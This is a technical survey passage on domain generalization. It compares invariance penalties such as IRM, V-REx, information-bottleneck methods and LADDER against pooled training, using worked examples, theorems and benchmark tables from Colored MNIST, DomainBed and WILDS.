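In Colored MNIST, I(Z; Y) is 0.390 bits if Z is the color and 0.189 bits if Z is the shape rule's output. Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so knowing the environment adds 0.0144 bits of information about Y if Z is the color, and none if Z is the shape rule's output. Both choices of Z take 1 bit to record, so the bottleneck term is the same for both. Shape therefore does better on the objective only if λ exceeds the 0.201-bit difference in I(Z; Y) divided by 0.0144, or about 14.

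None of these quantities is easy to compute for a neural network, so Li and colleagues approximate them:

1. An encoder turns each input into a normal distribution, and Z is a random draw from it.
2. One classifier predicts the label from Z, with loss Lᵢ. A low loss means a high I(Z; Y).
3. Another classifier predicts the label from Z and the environment, with loss L_d. The difference Lᵢ − L_d estimates I(Y; D | Z).
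4. The average KL divergence between the encoder's distributions and a fixed reference distribution is an upper bound on I(X; Z).

The training loss is Lᵢ + β · KL + λ · (Lᵢ − L_d). Li and colleagues call this a bound on the full objective, but that is doubtful for the difference in step 3. Each loss is at least as large as the entropy it approximates, so the difference between them can be too large or too small. If the second classifier trains poorly, the penalty is too small.

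Li and colleagues expect the bottleneck to help with pseudo-invariant features, combinations of spurious features that happen to be stable across the training environments, because adding such a combination to the invariant features increases I(X; Z). Their argument assumes that a pseudo-invariant feature alone can't reach the lowest training risk. But Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that spurious features alone can sometimes achieve lower training risk than the best invariant classifier. A bottleneck could then remove the invariant features instead.

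On the ten-class Colored MNIST, Li and colleagues report 74.2% for IIB, plus or minus 4.8 points, and 71.8% for IB-IRM. Their results for other baselines are hard to reconcile with those in the earlier paper by Ahuja and colleagues. They report 11.2% for pooled training, compared with 60.3% in the earlier paper, and 58.5% for IB-ERM, compared with 71.8%. On seven DomainBed datasets, IIB averaged 64.9% and pooled training 63.2% when tuned on a held-out training environment.

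IIB is very sensitive to the strength of compression, β. On rotated digits its accuracy was 97.3% with β = 0.0001 but 63.2% with β = 0.001. Raising λ from 1 to 100 changed the accuracy by only half a percentage point.

### When the spurious feature is simpler

The strongest challenge to the bottleneck is that a spurious feature can have lower entropy than the invariant one. The proof for IB-IRM avoids this case by assuming that spurious features are copies of the invariant ones with added noise. Deng and Jia drop that assumption and give a counterexample:

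- The invariant feature is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and its sign determines the label.
- The spurious feature is +1 or −1 according to the label in one training environment, and +0.5 or −0.5 in the other.
- At test time the spurious feature has the opposite sign.

Both features predict the label perfectly in training. The invariant feature has an entropy of 2.58 bits and the spurious one has 1 bit, so IB-IRM chooses the spurious feature and is wrong on every test example. (A nonlinear network could reduce the invariant feature to its sign, which also takes 1 bit, but then the bottleneck would have no preference.)

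Deng and Jia prove that pooled training, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail whenever the spurious features separate the classes perfectly across the training environments and have lower entropy than the invariant ones. They expect perfect separation to be common in images, which have many spurious features.

In their experiments, the bottleneck helped or hurt depending on whether the invariant or the spurious features were simpler. With three training environments, IB-ERM lowered the error from 0.45 to 0.22 when the invariant features had lower entropy, and raised it from 0.40 to 0.50 when the spurious features had lower entropy.

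Their remedy, CSIB, requires extra labels. It finds low-entropy features with IB-ERM and makes two versions of an example, one with those features set to extreme positive values and one with extreme negative values. A person then labels both versions. If the labels are the same, CSIB removes those features and starts again. CSIB had zero error on the problem where IB-ERM had an error of 0.50. On Colored MNIST, its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 43.8% for IB-IRM, but the other methods had no access to such labels. The labels are also harder to get for photographs, because someone would first have to produce a realistic altered image.

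*Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) raises the same concern about Colored MNIST, where color has lower entropy than the digit's shape. This is true if the representation records which of the ten digits is shown, which takes about 3.3 bits. To address this concern, the paper penalizes the same conditional mutual information as IIB.

### Crude estimates and lost features

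Variance can also be a poor proxy for entropy. A score that is always −10 or +10 has an entropy of at most 1 bit but can have a variance of 100, whereas a score spread evenly over 100 values between −1 and 1 has an entropy of 6.6 bits and a variance of only 0.34. Deng and Jia attribute the runs in which CSIB failed to the use of variance in place of entropy. Estimating mutual information directly is often intractable for high-dimensional data, as *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) points out. *Conditional entropy minimization principle* instead minimizes a conditional entropy and proves that, under its assumptions, this filters out spurious features, including with nonlinear classifiers.

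Recent work focuses more on the useful features that compression removes. According to *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026), a tight bottleneck keeps dominant features but discards subtle ones, while a loose bottleneck lets noise through. The paper's method tries to recover the subtle features layer by layer. Invariance penalties can cause a similar loss without any bottleneck. In a simulation with eight invariant and eight spurious dimensions, *DivIL* (2025) found that IRMv1 and V-REx learned some invariant features less well than others.

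*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, under full compression, a model trained on a single domain keeps no information about domain features that are independent of the class. Losing this information may help the model ignore backgrounds, but it also makes inputs from an unfamiliar domain harder to detect. The theorem doesn't cover a spurious feature such as grass, which is correlated with the class in training.

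The bottleneck is still in use for domain generalization. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) trains a student model without image-based guidance, which would pass on details specific to each domain, and anchors the bottleneck in text instead. It argues that a model has a finite capacity C, so that

I(S; X_inv) + I(S; X_sp) ≤ C,

where S is the student's output and X_inv and X_sp are the invariant and spurious parts of the input. Information about style then takes up room that the invariant part could use. However, this limit matters only if capacity is scarce, and a label with ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits.

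## The case for pooled training without a penalty

Nearly every method covered so far has a penalty weight or threshold that someone must choose without seeing the test environments, and pooled training avoids this. Its defenders would minimize the average loss and put their effort into more varied data, better pretraining and careful model selection. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, describe pooled training as "hard to beat" on standard benchmarks.

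### When labels follow the same rule everywhere

The simplest is that for many tasks a penalty has nothing to fix. Suppose P(Y|X) is the same in every environment, and let m(X) be the average label for a given input. With squared-error loss, the risk of a predictor f in environment e is

Rₑ(f) = Eₑ[(Y − m(X))²] + Eₑ[(f(X) − m(X))²].

The first term doesn't depend on f, and the second is zero when f = m. So m has the lowest risk in every environment, and minimizing the average risk finds it. Finding m this way requires a model flexible enough to represent it and training data that cover the inputs that will occur later.

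*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a stronger result. If the model class contains the true relation, then for a large set of covariate-shift problems no algorithm beats ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data by more than a constant factor. In linear regression with one input, the excess risk after n examples is about

(noise variance / n) · E_test[X²] / E_train[X²].

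If test inputs are three times as large as training inputs, reaching the same accuracy takes nine times as many examples, so the remedy for this kind of shift is more data.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how much data pooled training and IRM need. Take H candidate models with losses of at most L, an allowed excess risk ν and a failure probability δ. Under covariate shift, these numbers of examples are enough:

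- **Pooled training:** (8L²/ν²) · log(2H/δ)
- **IRM:** (8L²/ν²) · log(4H/δ), or (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ) if that is larger

Here ε is the amount of IRM penalty allowed, and L′ bounds the derivative that the penalty squares. Only the first IRM expression grows with H, so it dominates for large model classes. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 18.2 for IRM and 17.5 for pooled training. IRM's guarantee then requires about 4% more data and leads to the same predictor.

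The comparison changes if the inputs include an effect of the label (the anti-causal case) or a variable that shares a hidden cause with it (the confounded case). Pooled training still approaches the lowest average risk, but with the wrong predictor. In the regression example from the IRM paper, with noise variances of 10 and 20, the pooled coefficient on the effect X₂ converges to 15/16, or 0.94, and more data doesn't correct it. IRM provably gets within √ε of the right coefficients with about (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ) examples, but it also needs many environments. With n inputs and a label that is a polynomial of degree p in its causes, the number of environments grows like nᵖ, so ten inputs and degree two require on the order of a hundred.

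The paper's experiments use four versions of Colored MNIST. In the covariate-shift version, labels have no noise and only the mix of digits and colors varies. In the confounded version, color is an unreliable sign of whether the label was flipped. These are the test errors from 2020, in percent:

| Version | Pooled, 1,000 images | IRM, 1,000 images | Pooled, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
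| Covariate shift | 47.3 | 42.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Anti-causal (the original) | 78.0 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 32.8 |
| Confounded | 65.2 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| Anti-causal and confounded | 65.4 | 67.0 | 59.7 | 32.8 |

The top row supports putting effort into data. Both methods made errors because of color when trained on 1,000 images, and sixty times as much data nearly eliminated the problem. In the other rows, extra data did little for pooled training. IRM improved a lot, though 44.9% on the confounded version isn't much better than guessing. IRM's tuning was also favorable, because the timing of the penalty came from the IRM paper and every penalty weight tried was at least 10,000.

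A confounder isn't always a serious problem, either. In a regression with ten inputs and 50 examples, the squared error in the coefficients was 1.48 for pooled training and 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000 examples, it was 0.07 for both, because the bias of pooled training happened to be very small.

### Limited models and conflicting labels

Defenders of penalties can reply that real models are not flexible enough for the ideal argument to apply. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* concedes that IRM shouldn't help under pure covariate shift, but argues that equalizing risks can help by making a low-capacity model devote enough capacity to rare inputs.

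Suppose Y = X², the model is aX, and X is always 1 in one environment and always 2 in the other. Pooled training gives a = 1.8, with risks of 0.64 and 0.16. Equalizing the risks gives a = 5/3, with a risk of 0.44 in both environments, and group DRO gives the same answer. This has a lower risk than the pooled solution in any new mixture of the two environments where more than 59% of the inputs are 1. But a defender of pooled training would add X² to the model, which brings every risk to zero.

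Concept shift isn't always a reason to use a penalty either. Zhu and colleagues study posterior drift, where the best classifier itself changes with the environment. For instance, one group of annotators might call a sentence offensive 90% of the time, while an equally large group does so 20% of the time. The best pooled answer is "offensive", which is wrong for 45% of the labels. A classifier that takes the group as an input is wrong for only 15%. A strong penalty on risk differences would lead to a coin flip, which is wrong for 50% of the labels in each group.

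Zhu and colleagues prove bounds on how much such information helps. The best informed classifier's advantage over the best pooled one is at most the probability that the two disagree. It is at least that probability times the informed classifier's average margin when they disagree, where the margin is the difference in probability between its two most probable labels. In the example, they disagree on half the labels, with a margin of 0.6, so the lower bound is 0.30, which equals the actual advantage. Zhu and colleagues propose giving the model metadata, such as the annotator's age or other unlabeled texts by the same reviewer. This is an argument against plain pooled training, but the proposed method still minimizes an average loss with no penalty.

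### An online game over reweighted environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, defend pooled training without assuming that P(Y|X) is fixed. They replace the single test with a repeated game over a known set of environments:

1. The learner chooses a predictor.
2. An adversary chooses a mixture of the environments.
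3. The learner incurs its risk on that mixture, and can use the mixture to choose its next predictor.

The learner's regret after T rounds is its total risk minus the total risk of the best single predictor in hindsight. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider regret a more realistic criterion than risk in the worst possible test environment, since test environments are rarely chosen to maximize the learner's loss.

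They prove that no strategy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than log T. Pooled training on all the mixtures seen so far achieves this rate, so it is minimax-optimal up to a constant factor. The lower bound holds because the adversary can always force extra regret of order 1/t in round t, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T grows like log T. If the learner moves away from the pooled solution, the adversary can replay the average of the past mixtures, for which that solution was best. If the learner stays close, the adversary can choose a mixture whose risk has a large gradient there.

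For example, suppose the two environments have risks (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². Each mixture has a best value of θ between −1 and 1, and pooled training sets θ to the average of the best values from past rounds. The regret added in round t is the squared distance from that average to the new best value, divided by t, so it is at most 4/t. The average regret per round is therefore at most 0.21 after 100 rounds and at most 0.004 after 10,000.

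Rosenfeld and colleagues also let the adversary use negative weights, as MM-REx does. If the adversary can react to each move, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The best possible regret is of order √T when the adversary must fix its choices in advance, and pooled training with random noise added to the objective achieves it, given a way to minimize non-convex functions. But guaranteeing regret that grows more slowly than T is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. The risk extrapolation paper left open how negative coefficients affect training, and these results give a discouraging answer for the worst case.

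The theorem doesn't address most of the reasons for using a penalty. It assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and it lets the learner retrain after every failure. On Colored MNIST, pooled training on the two training environments would choose color and then err on 90% of the images in the reversed one. After that round, the average error across the three environments would be 0.40 for color and 0.25 for shape, so pooled training would switch to shape. Its regret per round would shrink from then on, but a penalty is supposed to prevent the initial 90% error.

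Pooled training's optimal rate also doesn't rule out other methods with the same rate. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that reweighting environments is the wrong model of extrapolation to new domains, because pooled training is optimal in their game but fails in practice.

### Good features under a bad last layer

Another defense of pooled training is that, although it fails, the failure lies in a small part of the network. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the pooled training environments and then froze everything except the final linear layer. In a step they call "cheating", they retrained that layer on data from all the environments, including examples from the test environment that were not used in the test.

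Accuracy was around 10 to 15 points higher than the state of the art at the time. It usually came close to that of a network trained end to end on all the environments, but fell about 5 points short on a few test environments. The same procedure did not reliably give good accuracy on pretrained features without fine-tuning, so the result wasn't just due to the very large number of features. The features learned in pooled fine-tuning apparently included most of what the new environment required.

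*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that a simple classifier could recover the core feature from a network's internal representation even when the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that group DRO's advantage over pooled training came largely from better weights in the last layer. Retraining that layer on group-balanced data made the two methods perform about equally well.

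Retraining the last layer this way requires data in which the spurious correlation is weak or absent. Domain-adjusted regression (DARE) is designed to work without such data. It rescales each training environment's frozen features to have the same covariance, then fits one linear classifier to all of them. A constraint requires the classifier to give every class equal probability at each environment's average feature vector. For a new environment, DARE uses the average of the training rescalings. Rescaling lets DARE keep features whose scale varies across environments, which an invariance method might discard.

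These are average accuracies over the held-out environments, in percent. Every method uses the same frozen features. "Reweighted" is pooled training with larger environments down-weighted.

| Dataset | Pooled | Reweighted | IRM | Group DRO | DARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
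| DomainNet | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 42.4 |

The IRM penalty seems to contribute little to the results in the table. IRM beats pooled training on three of the four datasets, but reweighting alone does almost exactly as well, and IRM's accuracy tended to fall as its penalty weight rose.

The better reply is that the hard part is finding the right last layer. On Colored MNIST, even if a network represented both color and shape perfectly, a last layer trained on the pooled data would still rely on color. DARE's largest gain over pooled training is 3.2 points, far less than the gain from using labels from the test environment. DARE also uses a penalty in practice, because its constraint is implemented as a weighted term in the loss.

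The features aren't always adequate, either. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), pooled training learns core features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Colored MNIST fails this condition because shape, the core feature, is noisier than color in training. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data, among other things, and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

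### Large pretrained models

The current case for pooled training rests on pretraining. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) treats domain generalization methods as highly effective in the era of ImageNet pretraining but less suited to modern foundation models, which already do well on benchmarks like DomainNet without any training on the task. It recommends studying how to fine-tune these models without losing their robustness, using data from a single or mixed source with no environment labels. A penalty could even do harm, since *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that naively forcing a pretrained model to be invariant could make it forget useful features it learned from diverse domains.

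The same paper also notes that the test domains may have been in the pretraining data, which would weaken the evidence. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by sorting a web-scale image collection into natural images and renditions such as drawings. When the researchers trained CLIP on only one of these domains, its performance on the other fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models, so scale was not enough without variety. Collecting the missing domains is still a sensible approach for pooled training, but it works only for domains that someone can anticipate.

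Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how closely CLIP's representation of each test image matched its representation of the correct label before fine-tuning. This score strongly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning on other domains. Accuracy ranged from almost 0 for poorly matched images to nearly perfect for well-matched ones. Whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image was a much weaker predictor.

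Every method in the comparison did poorly on the badly matched images, and the newer methods did no better on them than older ones. So pretraining seems to explain much of the recent progress, as defenders of pooled training would expect, but fine-tuning adds little where pretraining has failed. The leading methods mostly keep a model close to its pretrained state, so the results are weaker evidence about penalties that compare environments.

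Medical imaging is a harder case for both pooled training and invariance penalties. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning either all of a pretrained biomedical model or only its decoder with an ordinary pooled loss did not make it generalize to new domains. As its title indicates, the paper doesn't consider invariance sufficient either. Its own method trains on the pretrained model's frozen features.

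## Which shifts each penalty assumes and withstands

The methods differ first in what they assume stays fixed when the environment changes. Pooled training assumes that P(Y|X), the relation between the whole input and the label, stays fixed. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues instead assume a fixed mechanism for the label, meaning the rule and the noise that produce the label from its direct causes. If an input is an effect of the label, a change in how that effect arises alters P(Y|X) but does not change the label's mechanism, so their assumption allows concept shift as well as covariate shift.

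IRM requires only the label's mean, given the invariant features, to stay the same across environments, so the noise around that mean can differ. IGA's theory requires the label's whole distribution given those features to stay the same, including the noise. Koyama and Yamaguchi left Example 1 out of their runs of the linear unit tests because that distribution changes between the example's environments.

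| Method | Holds fixed | May vary | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | P(Y\|X) | P(X), within the range of the training data | Uses features whose relation to the label changes |
| Group DRO | Distribution within each training group | Proportions of the groups | The shift goes beyond mixtures of the groups |
| IRM | Mean of the label given the invariant features | Label noise and spurious features | Adds nothing when only P(X) changes |
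| V-REx, MM-REx | Label's mechanism, with equal noise at every input | P(X) and spurious features | Some environments are noisier than others |
| IGA | P(Y\|invariant features) | Spurious features | Penalizes causal predictors that leave useful unstable features unused |
| AND-mask | Direction in which useful features move each weight | Direction for spurious features | The spurious feature helps everywhere |
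| Fishr | Size of errors and frequency of features | Spurious features | Label noise or feature frequencies differ |
| CORAL | Distribution of the useful features | Background and style | The mix of classes changes |
| Information bottleneck | Labels that the invariant features determine, with support overlap | Spurious features, even outside their training range | The spurious feature is simpler than the invariant one |

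Several of these conditions follow from the model of images in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which assumes that core factors determine the label, while non-core factors such as the background only affect how the image looks. If the core factors have the same distribution in every environment, a predictor that responds to them alone has the same risk everywhere. For its average gradients to be equal too, the predictor must also ignore the non-core factors at every nearby setting of its weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that, under these assumptions, matching risks or gradients is necessary but not sufficient for ignoring the background.

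### When only the inputs shift

If P(Y|X) is the same in every environment, the whole input is already an invariant representation, so IRM's penalty is zero for the best flexible model. The penalty therefore doesn't move IRM away from the pooled solution, and according to the sample-size bounds, IRM needs slightly more data than pooled training to reach it.

V-REx reacts to any difference in risk, whatever the cause. Krueger and colleagues illustrate the possible benefit with two types of input, "costly" and "cheap". A fraction q of the inputs are costly. The model has to name the type but can't tell the two apart, so all it can do is answer "cheap" with some probability p. Mistaking a cheap input for a costly one costs u, and the opposite mistake costs v. The risk is

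R(p) = (1 − p)(1 − q) · u + p · q · v.

The risk has slope pv − (1 − p)u in q. The slope is zero when p = u/(u + v), and the risk is then uv/(u + v) for every q.

Take u = 1 and v = 4, with 5% costly inputs in one training environment and 10% in the other:

| Strategy | Chance of answering "cheap" | Risk at q = 5% | Risk at q = 10% | Risk at q = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training, group DRO | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
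| Exactly equal risks | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

V-REx also answers "cheap" every time until its penalty weight β reaches 50. Above that, p = 0.2 + 40/β.

This protection raises the average training risk from 0.30 to 0.80 and lowers risk only in environments where more than 20% of inputs are costly. A model that could distinguish the two types would have zero risk in every environment and would not need the protection. It helps only because the model can't distinguish them. That inability turns a covariate shift into a concept shift, much as relying on the background does when a model classifies cows.

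A milder version of the same problem arises when capacity is limited. In the earlier example with three types of input, IRM, like risk extrapolation, would predict 50–50 on the type whose label frequency varies. But IRM would divide its remaining capacity between the other two types according to how common they are in training, whereas risk extrapolation would divide it evenly.

### Colored MNIST with uneven inputs

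Krueger and colleagues built three variants of Colored MNIST to test V-REx against IRM when both kinds of shift occur together. The relation between color and label still differs between the two training environments, and a parameter p adds covariate shift. At p = 0, the environments have no overlap in the shifted feature.

- With class imbalance, p is the share of images showing the digits 0 to 4. This also changes how common each label is.
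- With digit imbalance, p is the share showing 1, 2, 6 or 7. The digits 0 and 5 are absent.
- With color imbalance, red and green each come in two versions, and p is the share of images that use the first version of their color.

V-REx clearly outperformed IRM on all three variants with the IRM paper's hyperparameters and three runs per setting. Those hyperparameters might have suited V-REx better, so the researchers also tested 340 random combinations for each value of p. They varied the network's width, the ℓ2 penalty, the learning rate, the number of steps, and the size and timing of the invariance penalty. For small p, IRM did not exceed 50% test accuracy with any combination. V-REx exceeded 50% in 4.4% of combinations with class imbalance and 23.7% with digit imbalance, both at p = 0.1, and in 2.0% with color imbalance at p = 0.2.

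So V-REx can succeed where IRM doesn't, but only about seven of the 340 combinations (2.0%) did, and "success" here just means beating a coin flip. Those seven would be hard to find without test data. V-REx's advantage also depended on the amount of shift. For p above 0.5, IRM often had more successful combinations, because V-REx more often learned a reversed color rule that did better at test than in training, and the researchers didn't count such runs as successes.

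These variants also suit V-REx in that the shape rule has the same risk in every environment. Class and digit imbalance change the distribution of the core factors, which breaks the assumption Zhang and colleagues use to derive equal risks, but the risks stay equal because the label noise is 25% for every digit. If 8s and 9s were much harder to read than 1s and 2s, an environment with more of them would have a higher risk even under the best shape rule, and V-REx would penalize that rule.

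### When one environment has noisier labels

Unequal noise reverses the ranking of V-REx and IRM. Let X₁ have variance 1, let Y be X₁ plus noise, and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 2. The label noise has variance 0.5 in environment 1 and 2 in environment 2. A predictor aX₁ + bX₂ then has the risk

(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)² · σ_Y² + 2b²,

where σ_Y² is the variance of the label noise. These are the quantities that the penalties act on, with environment 1 first:

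| Quantity | Causal predictor, X₁ | Anti-causal predictor, X₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 0.5 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Gradient in the weight on X₁ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient in the weight on X₂ | −1 and −4 | 4 and 4 |
| Derivative in IRMv1 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 |

V-REx gives the causal predictor a score of 2.5 + 0.5625β and the anti-causal one a score of 4. It minimizes this score, so it selects the anti-causal predictor once β exceeds about 2.7.

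That threshold compares only the two pure predictors, but at any finite β a blend does better than either. The best blend has a = 1 − b, and its weight on X₂ is 0.38 with no penalty, 0.46 at β = 2.7, 0.73 at β = 100 and 0.93 at β = 10,000. Any penalty therefore makes V-REx worse than pooled training, because it increases the weight on X₂, and no value of β yields the causal predictor. If X₂ reversed its sign in a new environment with label noise of variance 1, the anti-causal predictor would have a risk of 10 and the causal one a risk of 1.

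IGA has the same problem. At the causal predictor, giving X₂ a little weight would reduce the risk in both environments, but four times as fast in the noisier one. IGA penalizes this difference between the gradients, which disappears only when b = 1. With its inner gradient step turned off, as in Koyama and Yamaguchi's image experiments, IGA ends up relying on X₂ when the penalty is strong enough.

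The earlier point that label noise leaves IGA's gradients unchanged applies to recording errors, which enter after X₂ has formed. Here the noise is part of the true label and passes into X₂. Fishr penalizes the causal predictor too, because the variance of the single-example gradients for the weight on X₁ is 2 in one environment and 8 in the other.

IRMv1 measures only whether rescaling the whole prediction would lower the risk. Rescaling wouldn't help the causal predictor, which doesn't use X₂. In this example, the only predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty in both environments are X₁ and the constant zero, and X₁ has the lower average risk. But the result depends on which weights the penalty differentiates with respect to. The version that Chen and colleagues relate to gradient matching uses every weight in the classifier. If X₁ and X₂ both feed into that classifier, the gradients of −1 and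 −4 enter the penalty, so this version penalizes the causal predictor as well.

The behavior of the V-REx penalty near the causal predictor explains why V-REx goes wrong so early. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) classify penalties by the lowest-order term they add when a feature's weight is small. They use a model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights, so b is second-order in those weights and b² is fourth-order. A positive second-order term can remove a feature at a finite penalty weight, while a fourth-order term only shrinks it. In Colored MNIST, the gap between the risks is proportional to the reliance on color, so the V-REx penalty is fourth-order and the reliance shrinks but does not reach zero. With unequal noise, the penalty near the causal predictor is about 0.5625 − 2.25b. The second-order term is now negative, so using X₂ lowers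 the penalty.

Krueger and colleagues saw the expected failure in their own experiments, which used the simulated regressions from the IRM paper. They measured the mean squared error between the estimated and true weights over seven runs:

| What varies between environments | Weights measured | IRM | Risk extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in the effects | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Noise in the effects | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 |
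| Noise in the label | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| Noise in the label | Effects | 0.10 | 19.2 |

The very large error in the last row may come from weak effects. If X₂ is w · Y plus noise, exactly equal risks require a coefficient of 1/w on X₂, which is large when w is small. Scrambling the inputs gave similar results, with errors on the causal weights of 0.039 for IRM and 7.8 for risk extrapolation when label noise varied. A hidden confounder did not cause problems for either method as long as the label noise was constant.

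Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline, the variance of the label, from each environment's risk before comparing the risks. This didn't solve the problem, and when only the noise in the effects varied, it raised the error on the causal weights from 0.001 to 0.82.

A possible reason, based on the small model, is that the label's variance includes the part that X₁ explains. In the example above, that part is 1 in both environments, so the correction works and the causal predictor's adjusted risks are both −1. If the variance of X₁ also changes, as in the IRM paper's regression example, the adjusted risks differ and the correction creates the gap it was supposed to remove. The label noise itself would be a better baseline, but nobody knows it in advance.

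Unequal noise doesn't always make V-REx perform worse than IRM. V-REx beat IRM in the robot control tasks, which had both covariate shift and unequal noise. Krueger and colleagues take this as a sign that covariate shift mattered more in those tasks.

### Noise in the inputs

IRM loses its advantage when the noise affects the inputs. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dogs photographed in snow or water, which hide parts of the animal to different degrees. The paper's test problem has an invariant feature and a spurious one, each −1 or +1. The label agrees with the invariant feature 90% of the time. The spurious feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

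With no input noise and an infinite penalty weight, V-REx finds the invariant predictor, which has a loss of 0.18 in every environment. IRMv1 yields a predictor that relies more on the spurious feature than pooled training does. When that feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time, IRMv1's loss is 0.38 and pooled training's is 0.30.

Jin and colleagues then add a small amount of random noise to both features, with a different mean and variance in each environment. At an infinite penalty weight, IRMv1 and V-REx now both predict zero for every input, which gives a loss of 0.50. The best coefficient on the noisy invariant feature is about 0.76 in one environment and 0.78 in the other, so no single nonzero coefficient satisfies IRMv1 exactly. V-REx's requirement of equal risks fails for a similar reason.

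But an infinite weight exaggerates the danger, since IRMv1 collapsed only above a penalty weight of about 41 million. With a coefficient of 0.77 on the invariant feature alone, the risks differ by only about 0.006. For weights from about a thousand up to the point of collapse, the noise could make IRMv1 rely even more on the spurious feature, which is the more practical concern.

Their alternative, ICorr, computes the covariance between prediction and label in each environment and penalizes the variance of these covariances. Independent noise in the inputs doesn't change the covariance, and ICorr reached a loss of 0.18 with or without the noise. It would also pass the linear test above, where the covariance is a + b + b · σ_Y² and is the same in every environment only if b = 0. But the covariance between X₁ and Y equals the variance of X₁, so ICorr would penalize the causal predictor under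 a plain covariate shift in X₁. Jin and colleagues argue that input noise also harms IGA, Fish, the AND-mask and Fishr, because it changes the gradients they compare.

### When the relation to the label moves predictably

All the penalties above are meant to find one rule that works in every environment. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, argue that a fixed rule is the wrong goal when the relation between causes and label changes with some observable feature of the environment. In their wildlife camera example, a site in a cloudy forest may need a rule close to that of another forest site.

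In a regression on X₁, again with variance 1 and now with equal label noise, the true coefficient is 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 1.8 in a new one. Pooled training, group DRO and V-REx all give a coefficient of 1.5, which adds 0.09 to the lowest possible risk in the new environment. IRM, enforced exactly, gives X₁ a coefficient of 0 because no single coefficient is optimal in both training environments, and this adds 3.24. If the new environment visibly resembles the second training environment more than the first, weighting the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.7 gives a coefficient of 1.7, which adds 0.01.

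Jiang and colleagues prove a general version for classification. Each environment has a position c on a line, and the coefficients of the true rule change linearly with c. Let c₀ be the new environment's position, ĉ the position that the weighting arrives at, and c_fix the position of the fixed rule. The weighted rule has the lower risk whenever

|c₀ − ĉ| < √(μ/L) · |c₀ − c_fix|,

where μ and L are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the loss. With squared error the two bounds are equal, so the weighted rule only has to be closer to the target than the fixed one is. The result says nothing about how to get a good ĉ. For that, Jiang and colleagues assume that environments with similar styles have similar rules.

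Their method, LADDER, works as follows:

1. Train one encoder for content that predicts the label and another for style that identifies the environment, then freeze both.
2. Fit a separate classifier on the content features of each training environment.
3. Store the distribution of style features for each environment.
4. For a new environment, collect unlabeled inputs and measure how far their style distribution lies from each stored one, using an approximation to optimal transport.
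5. Average the outputs of the nearest environments' classifiers, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance.

The classifier thus never takes an individual image's style as input. A green background can't directly raise one photograph's score for "cow", but many green photographs from one site can increase the weight given to classifiers from other green sites. Zhu and colleagues also adapt predictions to the environment, but by giving the model metadata as an input.

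Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on FMoW satellite images, with years as environments, and on iWildCam camera-trap photographs. All methods used a ResNet-50, an old network by 2026. Macro F1 weights all species equally, however rare.

| Method | FMoW, accuracy | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 46.7 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
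| IRM | 46.7 | 29.1 | 34.6 | 6.2 |
| EQRM | 46.9 | 28.9 | 40.8 | 10.5 |
| ARM-CML | 47.9 | 29.5 | 54.1 | 14.7 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7 | 30.5 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
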